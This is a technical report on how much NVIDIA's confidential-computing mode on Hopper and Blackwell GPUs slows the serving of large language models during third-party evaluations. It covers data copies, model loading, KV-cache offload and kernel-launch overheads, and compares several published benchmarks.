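# How much confidential GPU computing slows the evaluation of very large AI models

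## What confidential mode protects and how its cost is measured

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep data secret from the operator of the machine processing it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit over a network, but a program has to decrypt the data to compute on it, and anyone who controls the machine can usually read it then. Intel and AMD built features into their processors to protect data during computation. In 2023 NVIDIA extended this protection to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, starting with the H100 (Hopper generation) and continuing with the B200 and B300 (Blackwell generation).

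One use of confidential mode is to let outsiders evaluate an AI model. The developer will not hand over the weights, because these billions of learned numbers are the model. The evaluator will not hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them and spoil the test. Confidential mode lets both load their material into a machine whose contents neither they nor the machine's owner can read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis from IBM Research and Ohio State University, lists joint work between parties that distrust each other among the technology's uses. The protection slows the computation, which raises the cost of running a model that fills eight expensive GPUs.

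### The protected machine

A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that runs on a physical host. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host's operator never holds. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode is a GPU setting that works only with a confidential virtual machine. When a GPU starts in this mode, its firmware wipes its memory and sets up a hardware firewall against the host. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine then establish encryption keys.

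Attestation checks that the machine is what its operator claims. The processor and the GPU sign a report of their identity, firmware and settings, and a verifier compares it with known good values before anyone releases the keys to the weights or the questions. This normally happens once, at startup, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* it adds no delay to individual requests. The report also covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. The developer and the evaluator have to agree on this software beforehand, because it handles both the weights and the questions unencrypted.

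The guarantee has limits, and speed tests do not check whether it holds. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, so a hostile operator can still shut the machine down. Gu and colleagues add that researchers have found several flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, and that anyone who breaks the virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection as well.

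### The path of one request

The evaluator's question arrives over the network encrypted, and software inside the confidential virtual machine decrypts it. The question is then stored in memory that the processor encrypts, so an operator who copies that memory cannot read it.

Next the question has to reach the GPU over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. The GPU would normally read it directly from the virtual machine's memory, but in confidential mode the processor blocks that access. Instead, the driver encrypts the question and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of shared host memory that anyone on the host can read, which is safe because it holds only encrypted data. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. Each message carries an authentication tag and depends on a counter that both ends keep, so the host cannot alter a message or resend an old one without causing an error.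 Copying through the bounce buffer is much slower than copying directly. Trusted I/O (TDISP), a newer hardware standard, would remove this step by letting a device and a confidential virtual machine exchange encrypted data directly.

The processor's commands to the GPU are also encrypted in transit. Inside the GPU, the computation runs on unencrypted data. If the model occupies several GPUs, they exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic, but Hopper GPUs do not. Each piece of the answer then returns to the virtual machine through the bounce buffer, the same path the question took.

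### GPU memory on Blackwell

Three studies from confidential-hosting firms disagree about whether data stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from Confidential.ai, says they do. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), from Phala, says that a firewall protects the memory and that the data there are not encrypted. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), from Tinfoil, also treats GPU memory as unencrypted.

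NVIDIA's documents suggest that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects GPU memory, at least on the large server chips. NVIDIA states that the H100's compute engines work on plaintext and that its high-bandwidth memory, which shares a package with the GPU die, "is not encrypted". The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. In the release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) describes the single-GPU mode of the B200 and of the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell card, in almost identical words. However, it mentions encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, and not for the B200, whose memory is inside it.

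This is an argument from silence, but it fits the threats NVIDIA aims to stop. Probing a circuit board is far easier than probing inside a sealed chip package, and NVIDIA leaves attacks inside the package out of scope. Asad and Grunseid also list copies over PCIe, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted, but not GPU memory. So the B200 blocks outside access to its memory without encrypting it, and the B300, which has the same type of memory, very probably does the same. Yin and Wang apply the firewall explanation to the RTX PRO 6000 too, which they also tested, but it looks incomplete for that card.

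### Three modes

NVIDIA offers confidential mode in three arrangements, which differ in how many GPUs one virtual machine can have and in what happens on NVLink.

| Mode | Hardware | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Processor–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | H100, H200, B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe | H100 and H200 servers with eight GPUs | All 8, with their four NVLink switches | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
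| Blackwell multi-GPU | B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe leaves the data that Hopper GPUs exchange with each other unencrypted, so NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine and treats the links between them as private. No other customer shares those links, but someone who physically tapped them could read the data. On Blackwell, a host can divide a server among several customers. Yin and Wang ran isolated confidential virtual machines side by side on one B300 server, in sets of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They also found that the host still runs the program that configures the NVLink switches, and that a customer cannot yet use attestation to verify that program or the routes it sets.

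The multi-GPU mode on Blackwell is recent. In August 2025 NVIDIA allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. In a thread on the company's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under driver version 590. Because the software is so new, any figure for several Blackwell GPUs should be reported with the driver version.

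### How a server runs a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a large amount of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the text at every step, the server stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which normally stays in GPU memory.

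A user experiences two kinds of delay. Time to first token is the wait from the request's arrival to the first token of the answer, and prefill makes up most of it. Time per output token is the average gap between the tokens that follow, so it reflects decode. Verma and Drean use the nearly equivalent term inter-token latency. An evaluator with ten thousand questions cares more about throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second over all requests, than about either delay. Throughput depends heavily on concurrency, the number of requests the server handles at once, because the GPU can advance many answers in a single decode step. The requests that share a step form a batch.

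The processor directs this work by sending the GPU kernel launches, each a command to run one function. A single step can take hundreds of them. The serving software can record a sequence of launches once as a CUDA graph and replay it with one command. Running without such graphs is called eager mode. Confidential mode slows each launch, so the difference between CUDA graphs and eager mode matters more when confidential mode is on. Widely used serving programs include vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Engineers have adapted some versions for confidential mode, and tests of adapted and unadapted software give very different results on the same chip.

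Large models also have to spread over several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, while a model of 400 billion parameters needs about 400 GB even at one byte per parameter. The way the engineers divide the model decides how much traffic crosses NVLink:

- Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs. Within each layer they must add up their partial results and all receive the sum, an operation called all-reduce. It happens at every step, and it is the heaviest user of the links.
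- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, and tokens travel to the GPUs that have theirs.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, and the GPU passes its result on to the next.
- Data parallelism gives each GPU its own copy of the model, or of part of it, and its own share of the requests.

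Servers often combine these, for example data parallelism for one part of each layer and expert parallelism for the rest.

### Putting a number on the slowdown

Overhead is the share of throughput that a server loses when its operator switches confidential mode on and changes nothing else:

L = 1 − (throughput with the mode on ÷ throughput with the mode off)

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction L, an evaluation that needs a fixed number of tokens takes 1 ÷ (1 − L) times as many GPU-hours. At an unchanged hourly price, the cost rises by the same factor. A 3% throughput loss multiplies the cost by about 1.03, and a 50% loss doubles it.

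Researchers report the same result in at least three ways, so different percentages can describe the same slowdown. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200 with unadapted vLLM 0.22 and a batch of eight. Turning on confidential mode reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each decode step produces eight tokens, one for each request, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds with the mode off and 6.79 with it on. This is a 1.50× slowdown (1,772 ÷ 1,179), a step about 50% longer (6.79 ÷ 4.51), or a 33% loss of throughput (1 − 1,179 ÷ 1,772). The cost multiplier equals the slowdown, 1.50.

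This confusion can occur within a single paper. Asad and Grunseid give 30 to 40% as the usual penalty for unadapted software and later put the effect on unmodified vLLM at about 50%. The first range is lost throughput and the second figure is added time. Taking 50% longer means losing about 33% of throughput, so the vLLM result falls within the range.

If a step takes a fraction x longer, the overhead, or lost throughput, is x ÷ (1 + x). The two are nearly equal when x is small, so a step that takes 3% longer means 2.9% less throughput, but they differ more as x grows. Verma and Drean found that inter-token latency rose by "over 100%" on unadapted vLLM at low concurrency, which corresponds to an overhead of somewhat more than 50%. The conversion assumes the same concurrency in both runs and a workload that consists mostly of decode. It does not work for time to first token, which also includes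 prefill and any time the request spent waiting. NVIDIA prints its changes in time per output token as negative percentages under the heading of relative performance. These minus signs must mean worse performance, since throughput fell in the same runs.

### What a fair test looks like

Most of the published Blackwell figures come from firms that sell the chips or confidential hosting, so the design of each test deserves scrutiny. Asad and Grunseid's test is a good example. They used one host with eight B200s, and both runs in each pair used the same GPUs, system disk, and data disk with identical model files. They changed only the GPU's confidential mode setting and whether the virtual machine launched with TDX protection, which together make up confidential mode as a customer would use it. Verma and Drean also switched GPU mode and processor memory encryption together.

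Asad and Grunseid's measurements leave out some smaller sources of overhead. Their baseline was an ordinary virtual machine, so their figure excludes any slowdown from virtualisation itself compared with running directly on the hardware. They also did not measure the time taken by attestation or by starting the confidential virtual machine. A long evaluation spreads these delays over many hours, but they might be noticeable in a short one.

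Tests need to be repeated because single runs vary more than the precision of the tables suggests. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model of 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with 32 concurrent requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Two single runs of this configuration put the overhead at 4.8% and 1.1%. When they repeated the test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, the medians gave 3.6% and 2.8%. They estimate the noise of a single run at about two percentage points either way. Verma and Drean generally measured each point once per mode, and Yin and Wang, who had the B300 only for a limited time, also report single runs. Gaps of 20 or 30% in their data are much larger than this noise, but a difference between 2% and 4% in a single pair of runs means very little.

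Confidential mode also creates measurement errors. The worst that Asad and Grunseid report came from a stale GPU. After a test in which several programs used it at once, a GPU could remain in an undefined state, with 100% utilisation, higher power draw and lower throughput. An early run in this state measured an overhead of 16% for a workload whose true overhead was 2%. From then on, they rebooted before every measurement. An evaluator who tests confidential mode only once, on a machine that has been busy all day, could easily reject it because of such an error.

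CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, normally lets a program measure the time between two events on the GPU, but in confidential mode this function can return negative values. Asad and Grunseid describe the restriction as a deliberate guard against attackers who infer secrets from precise timings, though NVIDIA's release notes list the function as unsupported for now and leave open the possibility that it will return. Asad and Grunseid instead timed their runs with the GPU's global clock register or used overall throughput. The fault can also slow the server, because some serving software times several versions of a function at startup and keeps the fastest. With a broken timer, it may keep a slow one, and the tester would then wrongly attribute the slowdown to encryption.

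Profilers, the tools that show where a program spends its time, are of little use in confidential mode because NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters, which could also leak information. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encrypted paths and the bounce buffers but enables the counters. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so nobody can profile a run that holds a real developer's weights or a real evaluator's questions. Asad and Grunseid used a debug mode to trace individual commands, but found that tracing added overhead, so they measured throughput in separate runs without it.

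### Computation inside the GPU

Confidential mode barely changed the speed of the arithmetic itself in Yin and Wang's tests on a B300. They first multiplied two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, the kind of operation that makes up most of a language model's work. The GPU performed 1,569.81 trillion operations per second with the mode on and 1,573.70 trillion with it off, a ratio of 0.998. They also chained 96,000 multiplications in one CUDA graph, with the weights already in GPU memory and no communication with the CPU during the run. The chain took 7.04 seconds with the mode on and 7.03 with it off. These are single runs, but they agree with each other and with NVIDIA's account of the H100, in which the compute engines work on unencrypted data at full speed.

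One of their results fits less well: in a test of GPU memory speed, the GPU reached only 0.912 times its normal value, a loss of about 9%, which they mention only as a modest drop. A slowdown this large across all memory access would matter a great deal, because decode spends much of its time waiting for memory. However, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead between −0.2% and 0.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 with adapted software, at concurrencies up to 32, which is too small to be consistent with a 9% loss of memory speed. The chips differ, so it would help to repeat the memory test on the B300. Confidential mode also takes up a fixed 700 MB of memory on a B200, too little to change which models fit.

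The large slowdowns in the vLLM runs must therefore occur where data and commands enter or leave the GPU, starting with its link to the CPU.

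## Moving data between the processor and the GPU

An H200 or B300 copies data from its server's main memory at about 55 GB per second with confidential mode off, but a typical program gets 10 or 11 GB per second with it on. The GPU and the PCIe link have the same capacity in both cases, so the difference comes from the extra work the processor does for every copy.

### One copy, step by step

Suppose a program in the confidential virtual machine wants to send a block of model weights to the GPU. The block sits in the virtual machine's encrypted private memory. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, describe what happens on an H100 once the program calls CUDA's copy function:

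1. A processor core reads the block. The memory controller decrypts it on the way, so the core works on plaintext.
2. The core encrypts the block again with AES-GCM, using a key that it shares with the GPU. AES-GCM is a standard cipher that also produces the authentication tag. It needs a number that never repeats for each message, and here a counter supplies it.
3. The core writes the encrypted block to the bounce buffer.
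4. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that only moves data, fetches the block over PCIe.
5. The copy engine decrypts the block with built-in AES hardware, checks the tag and writes the plaintext to GPU memory.

Both ends then raise their counters by one. To return results, the copy engine encrypts them into the bounce buffer, and a processor core checks them and decrypts them into private memory.

The GPU has dedicated circuits for AES-GCM, but the processor runs it in software. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, confirmed on an H100 that NVIDIA's software uses OpenSSL, a general encryption library, with help from the processor's AES instructions. Asad and Grunseid found the same on a B200. They also found that large copies are split into pieces: moving 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the processor took 17,505 decryption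 calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. The memory controller has its own AES engine, but it serves only the virtual machine's memory and uses a different form of AES (Yang and Jog, 2026, *LÆGIS*).

The processor and the GPU each work out the counter from the number of messages so far, without transmitting it. Each must therefore encrypt messages in the order it sends them, so the processor can use idle time to encrypt data in advance only if it knows exactly what the GPU will need next.

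These steps would be unnecessary if the GPU could read private memory directly. According to Gu and colleagues, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP block this because they treat every attached device as untrusted. The host's operator controls which devices are attached. Yang and Jog report that an unauthorised read of private memory returns only zeros. If the memory controller decrypted the data for the GPU, plaintext would cross PCIe, where the operator could tap it. Trusted I/O is meant to solve both the lack of trust in the device and the exposure of data on PCIe.

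### Measured bandwidth

These are the published rates for large copies to the GPU:

| GPU | Measured by | Mode off (GB/s) | Mode on (GB/s) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Tan and colleagues | 55.31 | 5.83 | 11% |
| H200 | Yin and Wang | 55.32 | 10.03 | 18% |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | 55.48 | 11.26 | 20% |

Copies from the GPU are about as fast. With confidential computing on, Yin and Wang measured 10.35 GB/s on the H200 and 12.08 GB/s on the B300. Even their RTX PRO 6000 reached 11.5 to 11.7 GB/s. So the GPU's generation and price hardly matter, as one would expect if the bottleneck is on the processor's side.

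The transfer rate depends heavily on the size of the copy, which Asad and Grunseid varied on a B200 with confidential mode on. The third column below is calculated by dividing the size by the rate.

| Size of copy | Rate (GB/s) | Time per copy | Share of one core spent on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 32 µs | 8.7% |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 µs | 9.0% |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 µs | 28.2% |
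| 1 MB | 7.21 | 145 µs | 49.6% |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 7.0 ms | 76.9% |

A 64 KB copy takes barely longer than a 4 KB one, so almost all of its time is fixed overhead. Software can therefore save a lot of time by combining many small copies into a few large ones. From about a megabyte upwards, the time grows with the size of the copy, and encryption takes up most of it.

### Why pinned memory loses its advantage

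Programmers normally speed up copies with pinned memory, which the operating system cannot move or write out to disk. Because its address stays fixed, the GPU can read it directly. With ordinary memory, the driver first has to copy the data to a fixed staging area. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read private memory directly, even if it is pinned, so pinning no longer avoids the extra copy.

Verma and Drean found that pinning memory can make copies slower in confidential mode. On a B300, confidential mode reduced copy speeds from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s for pinned memory, and from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s for ordinary memory. The engineers who adapted TensorRT-LLM switched some of its pinned memory to ordinary memory, and Verma and Drean count this among the reasons it outperforms vLLM in confidential mode.

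They could only guess that NVIDIA had not optimised the pinned path. NVIDIA's documents suggest a possible reason for the difference. NVIDIA (2025) notes in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* that CUDA reports memory allocated as pinned as "managed", a kind of memory that the driver moves between processor and GPU on demand. According to a reply in *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a separate driver then encrypts and stages the data, while CUDA's usual driver handles ordinary memory. Yang and Jog found that the separate driver encrypted data at only 1.3 GB/s because it calls encryption functions in the Linux kernel that do not run in parallel. They measured this during automatic migration of memory pages, so the rate does not apply to explicit copies, but it does show how slow this route can be.

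Pinned memory may also explain a discrepancy in the B200 results. Asad and Grunseid report copy speeds to the GPU of about 10 GB/s in two tests. Elsewhere they give 3.5 GB/s with confidential mode on and 51.6 GB/s with it off, but don't describe the test. It almost certainly used pinned memory, because ordinary memory reached only 19.2 GB/s on the B300 even with the mode off. The 3.5 GB/s is also just below the range that Verma and Drean found for pinned memory. But pinned memory can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and Wang's 55 GB/s baseline implies that they used it too, and they still got 11 GB/s with the mode on.

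Slow encryption is another possible cause. Yang and colleagues held their processor's clock at 2.1 GHz and measured 3.03 GB/s for transfers on an H100 and 3.36 GB/s for AES-GCM alone. But Asad and Grunseid used a single host throughout, so only a difference in software or settings could have slowed encryption on their machine. The choice of benchmark can also matter. Yin and Wang measured 11.5 GB/s on the RTX PRO 6000 with one benchmark and about 5 GB/s with another. For the B200, 10 GB/s is the better documented figure, and 3.5 GB/s is a plausible bad case.

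### Copies in parallel

A program can usually hide slow copies by running several at once through CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work that the GPU can process in parallel. In confidential mode, streams do not help with copying. Yin and Wang issued 32-byte copies from a B300 through one stream and then through sixteen. The average time per copy fell from 17 to 13 microseconds with the mode off, but only from 40 to 39 with it on.

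Using more processor threads does not speed up the transfer. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the B200 received 10.2 GB/s with either one thread or four, but only 7.8 GB/s with eight and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen, presumably because the threads interfered with each other.

Using more CUDA contexts does increase the total transfer rate. A context is a program's session with the GPU, with its own memory and its own channels for commands and copies, and a process normally has one. On the RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang raised the total rate from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24 contexts. On the B300, several processes together reached 34.18 GB/s to the GPU and 39.98 GB/s from it, or 62% and 70% of the normal rates.

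This result corrects Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that only about one core encrypts at a time for each GPU, and that the way to get more capacity is to use more GPUs. They measured a limit of 13.9 GB/s for AES-GCM on one core. Yin and Wang's B300 received data at more than twice that rate, with a processor from the same Intel family, so several cores must have been encrypting for one GPU. Asad and Grunseid had tried more threads, but only within a single context.

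The counters probably explain this. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 has eight logical copy engines, each with its own keys, and that each channel to an engine has its own pair of counters. The software has to encrypt messages within a channel one after another, but different cores can serve different channels at the same time because the channels don't share counters.

Yin and Wang also tested whether encryption speed sets the overall limit. When they disabled the processor's basic AES instructions and those that speed up the authentication tag, the combined traffic in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. This confirms that every copy depends on encryption by the processor. When they disabled only the newer instructions, which handle several blocks of data at once, traffic fell by just 3.4%. They conclude from this that the secure channels set the limit, rather than the cipher.

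That conclusion fits the case tested, which must have involved several contexts, since a single context carries only about 23 GB/s in both directions combined. The cipher matters more with one context, and in the B200 sweep it used 77% of a core. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it makes better use of wide instructions, which probably helps programs with a single context the most.

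Yin and Wang found that creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds and removing them took another 3.9. NVIDIA also limits the number of contexts because the GPU has a limited number of secure copy channels. The limit was 18 in NVIDIA's 2024 release notes for the H100.

### What a small copy costs

Published figures for the fixed overhead of a small copy range from 3 to 330 microseconds, mostly because the studies timed different things.

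| Time | GPU | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 µs | B200 | Only the setup of the cipher | Asad and Grunseid |
| 15 µs | H100 | Sending 32 bytes to the GPU, until the copy function returns | Tan and colleagues |
| 32 µs | B200 | A whole 4 KB copy | Calculated from Asad and Grunseid's sweep |
| 40 µs | B300 | A 32-byte copy from the GPU | Yin and Wang |
| 330 µs | B300 | Setup per copy, inferred from a running vLLM server | Yin and Wang |

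The first four are compatible. A complete small copy takes roughly 30 to 40 microseconds, and the cipher accounts for about a tenth of that. In Asad and Grunseid's sweep, encryption kept a core busy for only 9% of the time at these sizes, although they write that the cipher's setup dominates small transfers. Most of the fixed overhead must come from preparing the buffer, instructing the copy engine and waiting for it. Yin and Wang's small copies took 17 microseconds even with confidential computing off.

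Yin and Wang inferred the 330-microsecond figure from timings inside the virtual machine and a profile of vLLM, without tracing the driver or the copy engine. Their own 32-byte copies took 40 microseconds, so 330 cannot be a minimum, although they describe it as a delay on every crossing. Allocating new pinned memory does not seem to explain the figure, because the server got no faster when they changed vLLM to reuse one buffer. The figure may include time that a copy spends waiting behind others in the same channel. For a single copy on an otherwise idle machine, 30 to 40 microseconds is the better estimate.

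A copy also blocks the program for longer when confidential computing is on. With it off, Tan and colleagues found that the copy function returned within about 1.4 microseconds regardless of size, and the GPU did the copying in the background. With it on, a 32 MB copy blocked the calling thread for 5.25 milliseconds because that thread was encrypting the data. For small copies, this blocking does the most harm when a server reads back new tokens at every decode step.

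### Loading a model

Loading the weights is the largest transfer in most evaluations. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB open-weight model from OpenAI, with confidential mode on. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds on both the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000. Using eight loading threads cut this to 57 seconds on the B300, and fastsafetensors, a faster loading program, cut it to 36. Yin and Wang's own loader, which spreads the files over eight CUDA contexts, took 20 seconds. Creating the contexts in advance and removing them in the background reduced this to 8.4 seconds.

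Yin and Wang's figure of a 34-fold slowdown is misleading because it compares two loaders, both run with confidential mode on. They give no time for the default loader with the mode off, so their data cannot show how much of its 287 seconds confidential mode caused. The link alone accounts for little of that time, since 59 GiB (63 GB) would cross in under six seconds at 11.26 GB/s. The default loader loaded data at only 0.22 GB/s, so most of its time must have gone into reading and unpacking files and staging the data piece by piece. The gain from eight threads supports this, because threads do not speed up the encrypted copies.

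The same rates give an idea of what to expect from a very large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 TB of weights:

- At the default loader's rate, 1,000 GB ÷ 0.22 GB/s is about 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes.
- At the best loader's rate, 1,000 GB ÷ 7.6 GB/s is about 130 seconds, or a little over two minutes.

Four B300s have enough memory for these weights, but a server has eight, each with its own PCIe link and encrypted session. If the operator used all eight and the work divided perfectly, the first time would fall to about nine minutes and the second to about 17 seconds. The 17-second figure is optimistic, because the server's disks would have to deliver 60 GB/s. The weights also have to reach private memory before these transfers start, and Asad and Grunseid observed that disk and network traffic passes through its own bounce buffer, which the Linux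 kernel manages.

An evaluator has to load the model's weights once per start. Even a 75-minute load adds little to the cost of a multi-day evaluation, but it more than doubles the cost of a one-hour test, because the evaluator pays for all eight GPUs while they sit idle.

### Swapping models

Loading matters far more when several models take turns on one GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a single H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The server could hold only one model at a time. In 20-minute runs, requests for all three arrived at irregular intervals, in bursts, or at a rate that rose to a peak and then fell. The server completed 45 to 70% more requests without confidential mode, which means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

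Once a model was loaded, it processed requests equally fast in both modes. The slowdown came from loading, which took so long that the GPU was computing for less than half of each run even without confidential mode. With a deadline of 40 seconds per request, the server answered 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% without it. With a deadline of 80 seconds, it answered more than 90% in time in both modes.

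Loading takes up an especially large share of the time in this test because each answer was only 50 tokens long. The test also used software from 2024. An evaluator who tests one model doesn't need to swap models. One who compares several models on the same GPU, or uses a second model there to grade the answers, should finish all the work for one model before loading the next.

### Weights and cache in main memory

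When a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, some servers keep part of it in the processor's memory and load weights continuously. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB, using FlexGen to fetch the missing layers whenever the GPU needed them. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2%, nearly as much as the 91% drop in traffic over the PCIe link, from about 64 to about 6 GB/s.

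PipeLLM, a system designed to reduce this slowdown, predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is still computing. Layers are easy to predict because they always run in the same order. A wrong guess can waste a lot of work, though, because it can invalidate the counters for everything the processor has already encrypted after it. In tests on models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, PipeLLM kept the overhead below 19.6%. An evaluator with enough GPUs can avoid the problem by keeping all the weights in GPU memory.

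The KV cache is harder to keep in GPU memory, because it grows with the number and length of the conversations. When it no longer fits, a server can move parts of it to main memory and restore them later, which normally takes less time than processing the text again. Tan and colleagues served OPT-30B, which fits on an H100, and found little difference with confidential computing on or off at low request rates. At higher rates the cache overflowed, and the GPU sat idle while the processor encrypted the data being restored.

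Yin and Wang measured such restores on a B300 with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, where each request restored 1.1 GiB of cache. Confidential mode raised the time to first token by 131%, from 405 to 935 milliseconds. On the RTX PRO 6000 the increase was 43%.

Moving less data can reduce the slowdown. By default, vLLM copied far more of the cache to main memory than it read back. On the RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang configured vLLM to save only blocks it had seen at least twice. The volume copied out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds, with confidential mode on in both runs.

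Bandwidth explains only a small part of the delay on the B300. At the rates Yin and Wang measured, transferring 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds with the mode off and 105 with it on, a difference of 84 milliseconds. But the mode delayed the first token by 530 milliseconds. When they turned off a vLLM feature that prepares the next decode step while the current one finishes, the time to first token fell to 413 milliseconds, within 2% of the unprotected server's. Most of the delay came from the restored cache competing for the same channel with the small copies that vLLM makes at every step.

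## Sending commands to the GPU and reading results back

Once the weights are in GPU memory, a server that generates text moves very little data over the PCIe link. It still exchanges many small messages with the GPU at every step, because the CPU has to start each piece of work and then read back the resulting token. According to NVIDIA, the delay in submitting work often slows inference more than the lower copying speed does.

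### Why one token takes hundreds of launches

A language model has dozens of layers, each of which runs several operations in a fixed order. In the simplest case, the processor launches a separate kernel for each operation. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates this pattern with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus one multiplication that turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token. This makes 181 kernel launches per decode step. Real models also need kernels for attention, normalisation and other operations, and Verma and Drean put the total at hundreds to thousands of launches per step.

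During prefill, a kernel may process thousands of tokens and run long enough for the processor to queue up the next ones. During decode, a kernel processes only one token per request and finishes quickly. According to *Foundry* (2026), a paper about starting model servers faster, launching these short kernels one by one can take up a significant part of the total time, and that share grows as GPUs improve. vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that the processor often can't launch kernels fast enough to keep a Blackwell GPU busy, even without confidential mode, which makes each launch slower.

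With confidential mode off, the processor writes commands into a queue in main memory, called the pushbuffer, and the GPU reads them directly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that on the H100, with the mode on, commands and kernel code go through the bounce buffer like any other data. Gu and colleagues traced how this works in one of NVIDIA's drivers, where the GPU copies the encrypted commands into its protected memory, decrypts them, runs them, and sends back an encrypted signal when it has finished. They could only infer a similar route for ordinary CUDA launches, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed.

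Nobody outside NVIDIA has established which part of this route causes the delay. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, a small control processor on the chip. That is doubtful, because Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the driver in the operating system's kernel, while launches appear to be managed by CUDA's own driver, which runs outside it. Yang and colleagues profiled a launch on an H100 and found extra hypercalls, in which the virtual machine asks the host to set up shared memory. They also found that the first launch of any GPU kernel takes far longer than later ones, so some of this set-up may happen only once.

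A faster cipher would do little to speed up decode, because the studies agree that encryption is not the main cause of the delay. Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from set-up before the encryption, and encryption took up only 0.5% of processor time in Asad and Grunseid's vLLM run.

### What a launch costs

| GPU | Operation | Mode off (µs) | Mode on (µs) | Extra (µs) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
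| B200, alone | One launch | 3.45 | 15.7 | 12 | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, in a group of eight | One launch | Not given | About 31 | – | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | One launch among many in a queue | 7.4 | 26 | 19 | Verma and Drean |
| B300 | One launch, then waiting for it to finish | 14 | 55 | 41 | Verma and Drean |

In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU test, a launch took 4.6 times as long with confidential computing on. They report this as "3.5×", which is the extra time divided by the original time. On Blackwell, Verma and Drean measured ratios of 3.5 for a queued launch and 3.9 for a launch with a wait, compared with about 2.0 and 2.6 on Hopper. Yang and colleagues measured a smaller increase on the H100, 1.42 times on average, but they tested ordinary CUDA programs rather than language models. The penalty is clearly larger on Blackwell than on Hopper, although the exact ratio depends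 on the test.

The delay per launch also roughly doubles when a Blackwell GPU works in a group. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds with one GPU and 31 with eight, and concluded that the delay grows with the size of the group, but they tested no sizes in between. Verma and Drean found that the jump comes between one GPU and two, when the multi-GPU mode switches on. They found no such jump on Hopper and could not explain the one on Blackwell. If they are right, going from two GPUs to eight adds little to the delay. Both teams used driver 595.71.05, so a later driver could change this.

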